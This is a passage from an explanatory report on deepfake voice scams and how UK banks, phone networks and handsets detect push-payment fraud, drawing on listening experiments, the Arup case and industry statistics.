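| Lavan and colleagues, clones in a mixed set | 50 | 30% | 72% | 102 |
| Müller and Choong, 2021 game | 472 | 73% | 73% | 146 |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 game | 1,768 | 71% | 64% | 135 |

Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at recognising fake speech than in 2021 but trust real speech less. The comparison is not exact, because two of the three collections of real speech in the 2026 game did not exist in 2021, so the real clips may have been harder to judge. The game also played clips from the most deceptive systems more often, and its players chose to take part and were mostly young. Listeners identified only 61% of the fakes from commercial systems, the same as in Barrington's experiment. Müller works at Resemble AI, which sells one of the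 commercial systems in the test.

Listeners in these experiments knew that some voices might be fake, or at least could give the clips their full attention. A frightened grandparent is probably less attentive, and a phone line removes detail from the sound. Practice seems to help only a little. In the 2026 game, where players learned the right answer after every clip, accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after the fifteenth, and part of that rise may be because weaker players left. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses but did not improve their answers.

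Barrington's listeners did better with longer and unscripted clips. In a small follow-up with 30 people, they typically judged 77% of unscripted clips correctly, compared with 57% of scripted ones. The paper suggests asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep the conversation going. But the follow-up could not show whether length or spontaneity made the difference, and it used recorded clones, which could not answer questions. The advice may work less well against live voice conversion, where a person improvises the words.

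Nearly all these listeners were judging strangers, which limits what the results imply for scams that imitate a relative in trouble. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* tested the effect of familiarity by having 47 people rate clones of themselves and of a friend, and 47 others who didn't know the speakers rate the same clones. The second group tended to find the clones more trustworthy than the real recordings, while friends found them less trustworthy or about the same. Knowing someone well therefore gives some protection, at least to a calm listener, but the study measured impressions of the voices and not whether friends would have recognised a fake on the phone.

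### From a convincing voice to a payment

Victims can miss a clone and still refuse to pay, or notice one and pay anyway. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on telephone scams in which people often complied even after voicing suspicion. In the paper's own experiment, 22 participants heard the opening seconds of scam calls, with the same scripts read by people and by generic AI voices. They classified only 37.5% of the 16 clips correctly, worse than guessing. The result may owe a lot to the particular voices, since the experiment used only two human speakers and two AI voices. It tested only whether listeners could tell human voices from AI ones and did not ask them for money.

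For *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (2026), Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues gave each of 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of one scam call and asked whether they would do what the caller wanted. Across five scenarios, 16.5% said they would or might comply. The highest figure, 36%, was for a cloned voice playing a sister in distress. The caller's perceived persuasiveness predicted compliance better than anything else, including whether the listener thought the voice was human. A donation appeal read by a real person reached 33%, so much of the effect probably comes from the story.

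These figures overstate how many people would pay, since they include the undecided, and those who said yes did not have to send any money. But they may understate the danger of clones in one respect. The scam relies on victims recognising a relative's voice, which the experiment could not test because the woman on the recording was not the participants' own sister.

A much smaller study, *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), tested cloned voices in staged calls between seven pairs of relatives or friends. The researchers cloned one person's voice in each pair and used it to call the other from what appeared to be a trusted number. The cloned voice and trusted number together were highly persuasive, and participants thought they would work best in a family emergency. The only quick defence participants saw was a code word that the family agrees in advance. Fourteen people are too few to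 estimate a success rate, but a staged call is closer to the real crime than rating clips is. Asking someone else may be a simpler habit than using a code word. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025) found in focus groups with 37 people aged 65 or over that participants often relied on people they trusted to help them recognise scams.

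Heiding and colleagues also estimated what automated calls would earn. A human caller at American wages would lose about $27 an hour, while three of the six AI voice systems would make between $1 and $3 an hour. Even the best system would have to call around the clock for 226 days to recover an estimated $16,120 in development costs. Scam compounds do not pay American wages, so automated calling probably saves them much less than this comparison implies. But the estimate covers one design at one time, and running costs should fall.

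### The Arup transfer

The best-documented corporate case combined a fake voice with a fake face, and the target was Arup, a London-based engineering firm with more than 18,000 staff. A finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain, saying that the company had to make a secret transaction. The South China Morning Post dates the message to mid-January 2024. According to Fortune (2024), the employee was suspicious at first.

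He then joined a video conference with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. They looked and sounded right, and his doubts faded. Police told RTHK (2024), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, that he was the only real person in the meeting. The criminals had made the others from public video and audio, which they found on YouTube, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). The Hong Kong government later explained that the criminals had recorded the whole conference in advance, with no real interaction. The fake executive gave instructions, and the fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year*. They sent further payment orders by instant message, China Daily (2024) reported.

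Over about a week, the employee sent HK$200m ($25.6m) to five local bank accounts in 15 transfers. That is more than three times the total lost to all CEO scams reported by British banks in 2025. The police received a report on 29 January and had made no arrests when they described the case in early February. In May, Arup confirmed that it was the victim. According to Tech Monitor, the company told the Financial Times that the fraud had involved fake voices and images but that its internal systems were intact.

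Some later accounts make the technology sound more advanced than the police did. *Expose Your Disguise* describes what appears to be the same case, also with 15 transactions, but says real-time voice conversion let the scammers interact with the victim. In the official account, the criminals used a recording, which a question to the supposed chief financial officer on the call would have exposed. The employee had doubted the email but took the video call as confirmation. Calling the real chief financial officer on a number from the company directory would probably have prevented the loss, even if nobody had recognised the fake. The World Economic Forum (2025), which interviewed Arup's chief information officer, also stresses that the attack exploited a person's trust rather than the company's computers.

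Less information is available about later cases. Hong Kong police also described an employee of another multinational who lost HK$4m in May 2024 after a video meeting with a fake chief financial officer. Hong Kong government figures list three fraud cases involving deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people or scenes, between January and November 2024. One was a dating and cryptocurrency operation involving more than HK$360m. In 2025 scammers used a deepfake of a victim's acquaintance to redirect virtual assets worth HK$145m. According to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings*, this was the largest single fraud in a nine-month period with 32,142 cases.

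The known cases are very few and very large, because large losses get investigated and investigations are usually what uncover deepfakes. If a cloned voice helped someone steal £900 from a pensioner, there would probably be no recording to examine. The Hong Kong counts are best read as a minimum, and they provide little evidence of how common small cases are.

### Surveys that find clones everywhere

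Surveys of the public give a very different picture. In a 2023 McAfee survey of 7,000 people in several countries, one in four said they had experienced a voice-cloning scam or knew someone who had. One in ten said they had received a message from a cloned voice, and 77% of those said they had lost money. Trend Micro, another security company, reports that one in three people who engage with AI-powered calls lose money, with average losses above $18,000 across six countries. Both companies sell protection against scams, so they benefit when the threat looks large.

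The one-in-four figure needs the most care because it includes acquaintances. If everyone knows 50 people well enough to hear about a scam attempt, a scam that reached one person in 200 could lead roughly a quarter of respondents to report one. The next two figures can be compared with bank data. If 10% of Britain's roughly 55m adults had received such a message and 77% of those had lost money, there would have been about 4.2m victims. From 2020 to 2022 British banks confirmed about 558,000 APP cases of every type, most of them purchase scams. Even if only 56% of victims told their bank, as in the Payment Systems Regulator's 2025 survey, there would have been about 1m cases. Some victims would have paid by card, in cash or with gift cards, and McAfee's respondents may have included scams from earlier years, but neither explanation comes close to accounting for the difference.

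More of the conflict probably comes from how respondents decide that a voice was cloned. The listening experiments suggest that most people could not tell by ear. Someone who hangs up on a strange call will seldom find out whether the voice was synthetic, while someone who has paid "their son" and then spoken to him has reason to think it was. Respondents who report a clone are therefore disproportionately people who lost money, which would push the loss rate towards 77%. Some may also be blaming AI for an ordinary impersonator on a bad line. Heiding's 16.5%, which includes the undecided, is probably a better upper estimate of the share of people a typical call persuades, although it too comes from a survey.

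### Voice as a password

Some banks identify customers on the telephone by their voice. The bank stores a representation of the customer's voice from earlier calls, computes another on each new call and accepts the caller if the two are close enough. A clone is designed to produce a close match. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) argues that comparing a voice to a fingerprint is misleading, because speech can sound convincingly like a person without having come from them. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), a study of forensic voice examiners, warns that a clone may receive strong support for being the same speaker as the person it imitates. A bank that relies on voice therefore also needs to test whether the speech came from a living person.

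In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Federal Reserve conference he was terrified that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as authority to move large sums. He believed AI had already defeated that check. If criminals were exploiting this weakness on a large scale, British telephone banking fraud, a type of unauthorised fraud in which the criminal gets into the account by phone, should have risen. UK Finance reports that it has fallen.

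| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | £29.6m | £14.7m | £17.6m | £16.7m | £7.9m |
| Cases | 10,495 | 3,076 | 3,711 | 3,733 | 2,904 |
| Average loss per case | £2,820 | £4,780 | £4,740 | £4,470 | £2,720 |

Losses fell by 53% in 2025 and cases by 22%, both to the lowest levels ever reported. UK Finance credits voice biometrics, the technology Altman warned about, but adds that fewer people now bank by phone. The drop in phone banking probably explains much of the long decline. It explains the 2025 fall less well, because fewer customers should mean fewer cases but not smaller ones, and the average loss fell by 39% that year. Better checks on large transfers could have lowered the average, and so could the absence of a few very large thefts.

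These figures show that cheap cloning has not so far produced a visible wave of theft through British phone banking, but they do not refute Altman. Banks often check more than a caller's voice, and a criminal with a good clone may still fail the other checks. UK Finance does not publish how many callers the voice checks rejected, how many of those were clones, or how many calls customers made. Criminals may also have found easier targets, since mobile banking cases rose by 21% in the same year. The figures also do not cover clones that persuade a customer to make the payment, which would appear as APP fraud.

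### Software that listens for synthetic speech

Banks can add a synthetic-speech detector to the voice check. The detector in Müller and Choong's study uses a model that has learned the general structure of speech from large amounts of audio to turn each clip into numerical features. A classifier trained on labelled examples then uses those features to tell real speech from synthetic speech. The differences can be too small for people to hear. In the 2026 game, the detector judged 94.5% of clips correctly, compared with 69% for the human players.

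The detector did worse on two types of generator, catching 84% of fakes from autoregressive models, which build speech piece by piece, and 85% from diffusion models, which refine noise into sound. Its advantage may also shrink outside the test, because a detector learns the traces that known generators leave and a new generator may leave different ones. *Same Speaker, Not Human* notes that detectors with almost no errors on standard benchmarks often fail on unfamiliar data. Müller and Choong trained their detector on a mixture of public and internal data and took most of the game's fakes from public collections. The training data may therefore have included some of the same generators, in which case 94.5% is closer to a best case than to what a bank should expect against next year's software.

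Even a detector that kept this accuracy would be hard to use alone, because synthetic callers are probably rare. If a bank takes a million calls a month and 100 of them use a clone, a detector that is right 94.5% of the time on both kinds of call would catch about 95 clones and also flag about 55,000 genuine customers. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but let more clones through. The bank could also ask flagged callers for further proof instead of refusing them. That would be fairer to people who have lost their speech and use a synthetic version of their own voice, because even a perfect detector would flag them every time.

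Some developers embed an inaudible watermark in the speech their systems generate so that software can recognise it later. Barrington and colleagues think this could help, but expect scammers to switch to generators that omit it. A detector in a bank's call centre can also check only calls to the bank. If a scammer uses a cloned voice to call a grandmother at home, only software on her phone or in the phone network could warn her, and she may then pay through her banking app without speaking to the bank.

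## How banks detect a scam payment

UK Finance counted 519,433 APP fraud payments in 2025, and 486,050 of them went over Faster Payments, which moves money between British banks within seconds at any hour. Banks therefore have little time to spot a scam, and the customer is usually trying to get the payment through.

Alan is paying £4,000 to a fund he has trusted for weeks. Joan, another invented victim, is on the phone to a man who says he works in her bank's fraud team and is asking her to move £6,000 to a "safe account". The criminals have told both of them what to say to the bank. Both payments go through the same checks.

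| Check | What goes in | What comes out | How coaching defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation of Payee | Typed name and account details | Match, close match or no match | The criminal explains a mismatch away, or uses an account in the expected name |
| Risk score | The payment, both accounts' history, behaviour in the app | A number that the bank compares with a threshold | The victim starts small and pays calmly |
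| Warning or questions | The score and the customer's stated reason for paying | The customer continues or cancels | The victim gives a false reason and sees the wrong warning |
| Hold or call | All of the above and a conversation | Release, refusal or a call to the police | The victim vouches for the payment |
| Receiving bank's check | The account's age, its payments and its links to other accounts | Release, freeze or closure | Coaching the payer has little effect, but the money may leave first |

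### The name check

Before a customer pays someone new, their bank runs Confirmation of Payee, which sends the name and account details they typed to the receiving bank to be checked. The check covers almost 99% of transactions over Faster Payments and CHAPS, the system for large same-day payments, according to Finextra's *Confirmation of Payee reaches almost all transactions in the UK*. When coverage was less complete, Lloyds analysed a year of its customers' transfers and found that payments to firms without the check were up to 100 times more likely to end in a fraud report, according to Finextra's *Millions of Brits risking fraud by ignoring Confirmation of Payee warnings*. Criminals had good reason to open accounts at those firms, so the difference does not show how much fraud the check prevents.

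Joan should see "no match", but she may not know what it means. Lloyds found that only 24% of people would recognise the message as a sign of a possible scam. Australian banks introduced a similar check in 2025, and one institution reported that customers had abandoned more than 570,000 payments after a "no match". A little over 10,000 of those payments, under 2%, were going to accounts on the Australian Financial Crimes Exchange's list, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *Confirmation of Payee passes 150 million checks in year*. The rest probably included typing errors, unfamiliar trading names and criminal accounts not yet on the list. The institution had no comparison group, so some of these customers might have abandoned the payment anyway.

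Criminals can also get a match in impersonation scams, where the check should work best. *Open Banking Payments & Fraud Monitor* (Delesalle and Davey, 2026) reports that banks have seen payments to accounts opened in the victim's own name while a fraudster coached the victim. If Joan's "safe account" is in her own name, the match will reassure her.

### A score for every payment

Next, software estimates how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. It turns the payment into numbers called features, which represent facts such as whether the payee is new, how the amount compares with the customer's past transfers, and whether money has just arrived from a savings account. Mastercard, which sells a scoring service to banks, lists account names, payment values, the history of payer and payee, and the payee's links to accounts associated with scams as inputs. The amount alone is a poor guide, since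 the average fraudulent Faster Payment in 2025 was £948, compared with £727 for all single immediate payments (instant transfers other than standing orders and payments set up for a later date).

Banks usually produce the score with supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from past payments labelled as fraudulent or genuine. One common method, XGBoost, builds many small decision trees in sequence, with each new tree correcting the errors of those before it. The model scores each new payment, and the bank acts on those that score above a threshold it chooses.

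Behavioural signals show how the customer is using the app. Long pauses, unusual typing, or a phone call in progress can be a sign that someone is dictating instructions. BioCatch says its software can detect subtle anomalies even when the customer has logged in with valid credentials. The software should work better on Joan, who keeps stopping to listen, than on Alan, who believes in his investment and types as he always does.

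Scams like Alan's also put wrong labels in the training data. Until he reports the fraud, perhaps a year or more later, the bank records his transfers as genuine, and a model trained on those records learns to treat similar payments as safe. Purchase scams usually come to light within days, so the bank can label them correctly sooner, and the model should adapt to them faster than to investment scams.

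### Why most alerts are false

Suppose one payment in 10,000 is a scam, and a bank's model catches 80% of scams while flagging only 0.1% of honest payments. Even with these good results, only about 7% of the alerts would be scams, because scams are as rare here as cloned callers were in the voice-detector example. The real numbers are close to these. Pay.UK, which runs Faster Payments, counted 5,548m payments in 2025, including 4,738m single immediate payments (*Annual summary of payment statistics 2025*, 2026). The table applies the same hypothetical model to each total.

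| | Example | All Faster Payments, 2025 | Single immediate payments, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 10m | 5,548m | 4,738m |
| Scam payments | 1,000 | 486,050 | 486,050 |
| Scams as a share of payments | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 11,400 | 1 in 9,700 |
| Scams caught (80%) | 800 | 388,840 | 388,840 |
| Honest payments flagged (0.1%) | 9,999 | 5.55m | 4.74m |
| Share of alerts that are scams | 7.4% | 6.6% | 7.6% |

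Single immediate payments are the better comparison, since few victims pay by standing order. The scam count is probably too low, because it leaves out payments that banks stopped and victims who never told their bank. If the true number were twice as high, 14% of alerts would be scams. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, counted each scam when it happened, not when the bank closed the case. It found an average of around 35,000 scam payments a month since October 2024, which over a year would be about 1 in 11,300 single immediate payments.

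Delesalle and Davey give a much higher rate, 1 in 2,500, for the whole payments industry. Their figure includes online card payments and unauthorised fraud, so it describes a different problem.

Alerts can still be worth checking when only 7.6% of them are scams. The hypothetical model would produce about 14,000 alerts a day across all banks, of which about 1,100 would be scams. If each alert took ten minutes, roughly 300 people working eight-hour days could handle them. The expected loss per alert would be about £72 (7.6% of £948), far more than ten minutes of staff time should cost. The larger burden would fall on the 13,000 honest customers a day whose payments the banks interrupt, and on the banks if those customers leave. A ten-minute call may also be too short to change the mind of someone like Alan.

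Banks can raise the share of alerts that are real scams by focusing on first payments to new payees. Suppose these make up a fifth of all payments and every scam begins with one. About 16% of the same model's alerts would then be scams. But the bank would ignore later payments to the same payee, and APP cases averaged 2.1 payments in 2025. More than half of fraudulent payments were therefore the second or later in their case, though some of those went to a different mule account.

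### Warnings, questions and holds

When a payment scores above the threshold, the bank can show a warning, ask questions, hold the payment or refuse it. Many apps ask the customer to choose a reason for the payment and show a matching warning. If Alan selects "paying a friend", as his account manager advised, the app will show him a warning about the wrong scam.

Warnings also become less effective when customers see them often. Steven Murdoch, a security researcher then at the software company OneSpan, warned in IBS Intelligence that name checks could cause "warning fatigue". He was also concerned that victims would be unfairly held liable, because the voluntary refund code at the time excused banks that had shown a name-check warning. Under the mandatory refund rules, customers are also expected to consider relevant warnings, so a warning can affect who bears the loss even when it does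 not prevent the payment.

The evidence that warnings prevent scams is weak. UK Finance says that advertising campaigns and messages during the payment probably caused the fall in police and bank impersonation scams, but better detection and new refund rules arrived at the same time. Australian customers spent about three times longer looking at a "no match" result than at a match, which shows that they noticed it but not that they understood it. A bank could test its warnings by showing different ones to randomly chosen customers and comparing how many later reported a scam.

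A bank can learn more by talking to a customer than by showing a warning. Suppose a bank calls the customers behind 1,000 alerts, of which 76 are scams, and correctly clears 90% of the honest customers. If 30% of the victims convince the caller that their payments are genuine, 53 scams and 92 honest payments remain under suspicion, so 37% of the remaining payments are scams. If scammers' coaching raises the share of victims who convince the caller to 60%, only 30 scams remain and the proportion falls to 25%. The call still narrows the search, but the bank wrongly clears 23 more of the scams its model had flagged.

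Branch staff can also notice signs of a scam that an app cannot detect. UK Finance describes two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 and returned to their bank in April 2025 for another £15,000. The roofers had followed them there and were waiting outside in their van. A staff member called the police, who arrested both roofers on suspicion of fraud.

Delaying a payment can also help. British banks used to have to process or refuse a payment by the end of the next business day. Banking Exchange's *UK mandates banks to reimburse bank transfer fraud victims* reported a Treasury proposal to let them delay a payment by 72 hours if they had reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, and a law to that effect came into force in October 2024. A delay weakens scams that depend on urgency. Joan might hang up and speak to her daughter, although Alan's account manager could extend the deadline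 for his fund. Because most alerts are false, a high score alone may be a weak reason to delay somebody's house deposit for days.

Neither UK Finance's annual report nor Frontier Economics' *Independent APP scams evaluation final report presentation* measures the effect of these delays. The presentation lists both Confirmation of Payee and the delayed-payments law as outside the evaluation's scope. The evaluation found that stronger controls seem to have added friction to some payments, with limited evidence of wider harm to consumers or businesses.

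### Finding the accounts that receive the money

The receiving bank can look for signs of a mule account, such as money arriving from several strangers and leaving within minutes, without having to persuade a victim who believes the scam. Frontier Economics found that payment firms had strengthened their checks on incoming as well as outgoing money since 2023, partly because receiving banks now share the cost of refunds.

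Checks on payments between accounts often treat the accounts as points on a graph and the payments as lines between them. In a "fan-in", many accounts pay into one, and in a "fan-out", one account pays many. A new account with no suspicious payments of its own may stand out because it keeps sending money to an account that the bank has already closed.

A single bank sees only part of this graph, because criminals move money between banks. *Project Hertha*, by the Bank of England and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, tested how much a view of the whole payment system would help. The team built an artificial data set modelled on Britain, with 1.8m bank accounts, 308m transactions and 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types. It trained models on seven types using the first nine months of data, then tested them on the last three months,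 which included the other three types.

In the comparison, the banks had detailed data about their own customers, while the payment system had only times, amounts, payment purposes and coded account identifiers. Every model flagged 1% of accounts.

| Share of criminal accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types of scheme | 52% | 48% | 57% |
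| New types of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All schemes | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The banks did best when they fed the payment system's score into their own models and learned from past cases when to rely on it. This found 12% more criminal accounts overall and 26% more in new types of scheme. The gains were largest in schemes spread over many accounts at several banks. Models that looked for unusual patterns without labelled examples found only 6% of the criminal accounts, and 92% to 95% of their alerts were false. Banks therefore need to tell the payment system which of its warnings were correct, or its model will have few labelled examples to learn from.

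When the team flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of the alerts were false. Lowering the threshold enough to find 51% of criminal accounts raised that share to 73%. Even then, a much larger share of alerts was correct than for individual payments, partly because 1% of the accounts in the training data were criminal, against 0.04% of the transactions. At that 1% rate, if a model caught 80% of criminal accounts and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, 89% of its alerts would be correct. Searching for mule accounts is therefore statistically easier than searching for scam payments.

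The results may not carry over fully to real banks. The researchers designed the schemes from published reports and expert advice, so the models may have found patterns that real criminals avoid. They also left out business accounts, although Delesalle and Davey report that criminals use these to get higher payment limits and disguise the purpose of a transfer. Most importantly, the test measured criminal accounts found, not money saved. Finding Alan's mule account an hour after his £4,000 has passed through it protects later victims but does not prevent his loss.

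Mule accounts are also becoming harder to screen when they are opened. Banks told Delesalle and Davey that fraudsters had begun using deepfakes at that stage. Some customers become mules without realising it, so an account with a long, genuine history can still be a mule account.

### How much shared scores add

Commercial trials have used real payments, but most of their published results come from companies that sell the technology. In May 2024 Pay.UK announced the results of a three-month trial with Visa, Synectics Solutions and Featurespace, all of which sell fraud detection. Each company received historic Faster Payments data from participating banks and built its own model. According to *Pay.UK's fraud detection pilot exceeds expectations*, fraud detection rose by 40% on average at a false positive rate of 5:1, and the service would detect over £112m of fraud a year. That is 29% of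 the £380m lost to APP fraud over Faster Payments in 2023.

The 5:1 rate presumably means five honest payments flagged for every scam caught, so 17% of alerts would be scams. At the real base rate of scams, a model that catches 40% of scam payments can achieve 5:1 only if it flags no more than about one in 4,900 honest payments.

Featurespace says that its model detected 43%, by value, of the fraud that had passed the banks' existing controls. It estimates that pooling data across banks adds roughly 5% to 15%, depending on the bank's size and type. If the two figures are comparable, most of the 43% came from applying a better model to data the banks already had. The 5% to 15% range is close to Project Hertha's 12%, although Featurespace's estimate comes from a vendor using real payments and Project Hertha's from central banks using artificial data.

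Detecting £112m of fraud would not save the full £112m. The researchers could check in historic data whether a payment later proved fraudulent, but not whether a warning would have stopped the victim from paying. Criminals had also had no chance to adapt to the new model. Delesalle and Davey report that fraud through some third-party payment services rose at one bank for a time and then seemed to move to another, which could reflect such adaptation or a reporting lag.

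Mastercard makes a stronger claim for its shared score, Consumer Fraud Risk, which it launched in 2023. Mastercard's *Prevent, Protect and Recover* (2025) says that 15 banks, handling 90% of British transfers between accounts, use the score, and credits it with "a key role" in cutting the number of APP fraud cases by 20% in 2024. The 20% figure comes from UK Finance's 2025 report, but UK Finance has since revised its data. Its 2026 report shows 232,427 cases in 2023 and 231,474 in 2024, a fall of 0.4%. The score may still have prevented fraud that would otherwise have occurred, but the revised figures no longer show the large fall that Mastercard cited.

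Banks could also share the information behind a score. Under *Enhanced Data Exchange (EDEx)*, a Pay.UK project, the sending and receiving banks would exchange agreed data before a payment goes ahead. Pay.UK was still asking firms for advice on the design in October 2025. In another trial, services that start payments on a customer's behalf told banks the purpose of each payment and whether they had a contract with the merchant. Delesalle and Davey say this helped banks identify fraud and avoid stopping honest payments, but they give no figures.

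### Where generative AI comes in

The models in these trials mostly classify payments or accounts as likely or unlikely to be fraudulent, which banks were using machine learning to do long before ChatGPT. Generative models learn to produce new data like their training data, such as the next word in a message or the next payment in a series. They can also help detect fraud, because a model that predicts a customer's normal payments well should also detect an abnormal one.

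Featurespace tested two models on the same trial data. The first detected £138.7m of fraud, and a later generative model, Tallier, detected £180m (56%), which is 30% more, at the same 5:1 false-alarm rate, according to Business Weekly's *Featurespace and Pay.UK pilot takes scam-busting tech to new heights*. But these are the vendor's own figures, and Featurespace may have done better partly because it was working on the problem for a second time.

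Project Hertha is more independent, and its results are mixed. It compared a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, with XGBoost. It scored each on average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model ranks criminal accounts above honest ones. For the payment system, the transformer raised the score on new types of scheme from 0.10 to 0.23. For banks looking for known types, it was slightly worse, at 0.49 against 0.52. Its main advantage may therefore be in recognising new schemes, though it is harder to explain to an investigator. The project also used generative models to create the artificial customers and transactions for the test, which avoided exposing real people's payments.

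None of these systems reads a conversation. A language model could examine the messages Alan received, ask him questions based on his answers instead of a fixed list, or summarise a case for an investigator. But the bank sees Alan's messages only if he shares them, and a chatbot may help a customer who already has doubts much more than one a scammer has prepared for its questions. There are few published measurements of language models doing this work at banks, and to be useful they would need to compare the models with ordinary warnings and staff.

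### 70p in the pound, and no figure for APP fraud

UK Finance's figures for cards, cheques and remote banking together show how the prevention rate for unauthorised fraud has changed since 2020.

| Unauthorised fraud | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevented | £1,616m | £1,365m | £1,168m | £1,252m | £1,510m | £1,681m |
| Lost | £784m | £730m | £727m | £709m | £744m | £703m |
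| Share stopped | 67% | 65% | 62% | 64% | 67% | 70% |

Between 2022 and 2025 the value of attempted fraud in this part of payment fraud rose by 26%, but the share that got through fell from 38% to 30%, so losses fell by 3%. But banks stopped a share of attempted fraud only three percentage points higher in 2025 than in 2020, so part of the improvement since 2022 was a recovery. The totals may also depend on how banks count repeated attempts on one card, and a few large forged cheques can change them.

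A rate like this is hard to calculate for APP fraud, and not only because the customer vouches for the payment. A bank can end an attack on a stolen card by cancelling the card, but if it blocks Alan's transfer, his account manager can still tell him to try again from another bank. If that payment goes through, the same £4,000 would be counted as both prevented and lost.

The value of a stopped scam is also unclear. If a bank persuades an investment-scam victim to abandon a first payment of £250, it has prevented at least £250 of fraud. But the average investment case in 2025 cost almost £14,900, so the bank could claim to have saved that much. Some abandoned payments may be genuine ones that the customer did not bother to repeat. Banks could publish a rate counting only blocked payments that the customer later agreed were scams, but this would leave out victims who never accepted this.

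Victims lost £35.8m through APP payments made in bank branches in 2025, while the Banking Protocol saved £58.8m. These figures suggest that staff and police stopped about 62% of attempted fraud in branches by value. This estimate is probably too high, because the scheme also covers cash withdrawals and card payments. Branches handled only 1% of fraudulent APP payments that year, while mobile banking handled 79%. UK Finance gives no figure for the APP fraud that banks stopped in mobile banking.

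## Stopping scams on platforms, phone networks and handsets

By the time a bank can act, the victim has usually decided to pay. Platforms, phone networks and phones can act before the scammer has won the victim's trust.

### Where the cases begin

UK Finance records how each scam first reached its victim. UK Finance (2025) reports that 66% of cases started online in the first half of 2025, and Business Quarter gives 58% for the first half of 2026.

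| Where the scam began | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, share of cases | 78% | 76% | 70% | 66% | 58% |
| Telecoms, share of cases | 18% | 16% | 16% | 17% | 16% |
| Unknown, share of cases | 1% | 5% | 10% | 11% | not available |
| Online, share of losses | 36% | 30% | 29% | 32% | 33% |
| Telecoms, share of losses | 45% | 43% | 36% | 28% | 33% |
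| Unknown, share of losses | 4% | 11% | 18% | 24% | not available |

The online share has fallen, but if the shares hold for all APP cases, the number that started online barely changed, from about 162,000 in 2022 to 164,000 in 2025. It rose from about 73,000 in the first half of 2025 to 80,000 in the first half of 2026. Scams that begin by phone or text are rarer but cost victims more. In 2025 the average loss was roughly £1,100 for a case that began online, £3,800 for one that began by phone or text, and £5,100 where the origin was unknown.

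The shares come from a system that banks use to alert each other to stolen money. The victim tells the bank where the scam began. UK Finance receives only totals, after the banks have closed their cases. It does not check the entries, though it considers the totals consistent with industry trends.

Victims may not know where a scam began. *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Volume 1* (2026), from Britain's communications regulator Ofcom, reports a test in which only 3% of people correctly identified all six examples of online advertising. Of those who had engaged with a fraudulent advert, 21% took between a few days and more than a month to realise it was fraudulent. Alan, for example, could reasonably name either the advert or the messages that followed as the start of the scam.

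Two comparisons suggest that the banks' figures understate the online share. Purchase scams, which usually start on an online platform, made up 71% of cases in 2025, but only 66% of cases were recorded as online. Ofcom cites evidence that 96% of investment scams originate online. If the same share applied to the money lost, investment scams alone would account for £213m of online losses, but the banks' figures imply only £184m for online scams of every type.

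The trend for phone scams is just as uncertain. Recorded telecoms losses fell from about £218m in 2022 to £161m in 2025, while losses of unknown origin grew from £19m to £138m. If most of the unknown cases had begun by phone, phone losses would have risen. The growth of investment scams, which victims discover late, probably explains some of the increase in unknown origins, and changes in what banks record could explain more.

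"Online" also covers much more than adverts, including marketplace listings, ordinary posts and dating profiles. Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* attributes the whole 66% to social media, but the data do not show this.

### Calls and texts

Phone companies can block some scam calls because criminals often disguise their numbers. A caller abroad can make a British number appear on the victim's screen, which is known as spoofing. A network can safely block a call that arrives from abroad showing a British landline number, since few genuine calls look like that. Calls showing a British mobile number are harder to block because the caller may be a customer on holiday, so the network has to check whether that phone is abroad.

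Scammers can also spoof texts by putting a bank's name in place of the sender's number, and the victim's phone may then file the text among genuine messages from that bank. Networks can keep a register of who may use each name and filter out texts containing known scam links, but they cannot read messages sent through encrypted apps such as WhatsApp, where criminals can move a conversation after the first contact.

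Criminals can also obtain real British numbers. Ofcom already expects phone companies to check the identity of businesses they pass blocks of numbers to, according to its *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Volume 3* (2026). These checks matter more as the blocking of spoofed calls improves, because a scammer with a genuine number does not need to spoof one.

The effect of call blocking on fraud losses is hard to measure. Networks can count the calls they block, but most of those calls would have failed anyway, and scammers can dial again at almost no cost.

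Scams Signal, the mobile networks' live feed to banks, should help most when victims are on the phone to the criminal while they pay. A bank that spots an unusual payment can use the feed to check whether the customer is on a call.

In the earlier example, a bank's model flags 1,000 payments, of which 76 are scams. If a fifth of the scam victims but only 1% of the honest customers are on a suspicious call, Scams Signal picks out about 15 scams and nine honest payments. Over 60% of the payments it picks out are then scams, compared with under 8% of all the flagged payments. It doesn't help the other 61 victims, and it wouldn't have helped Joan if the criminal had called through an internet app. UK Finance lists Scams Signal among the industry's achievements but does not say how much fraud it has stopped.

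### Phones that listen and bots that answer

Software on a phone can analyse conversations that the bank and the network cannot. Google's scam detector, available on some Pixel phones, uses a small language model to analyse a call as it happens and warns the user if the caller behaves like a scammer. Similar software can check incoming messages. Because the analysis happens on the phone, the conversation does not have to go to a company's servers.

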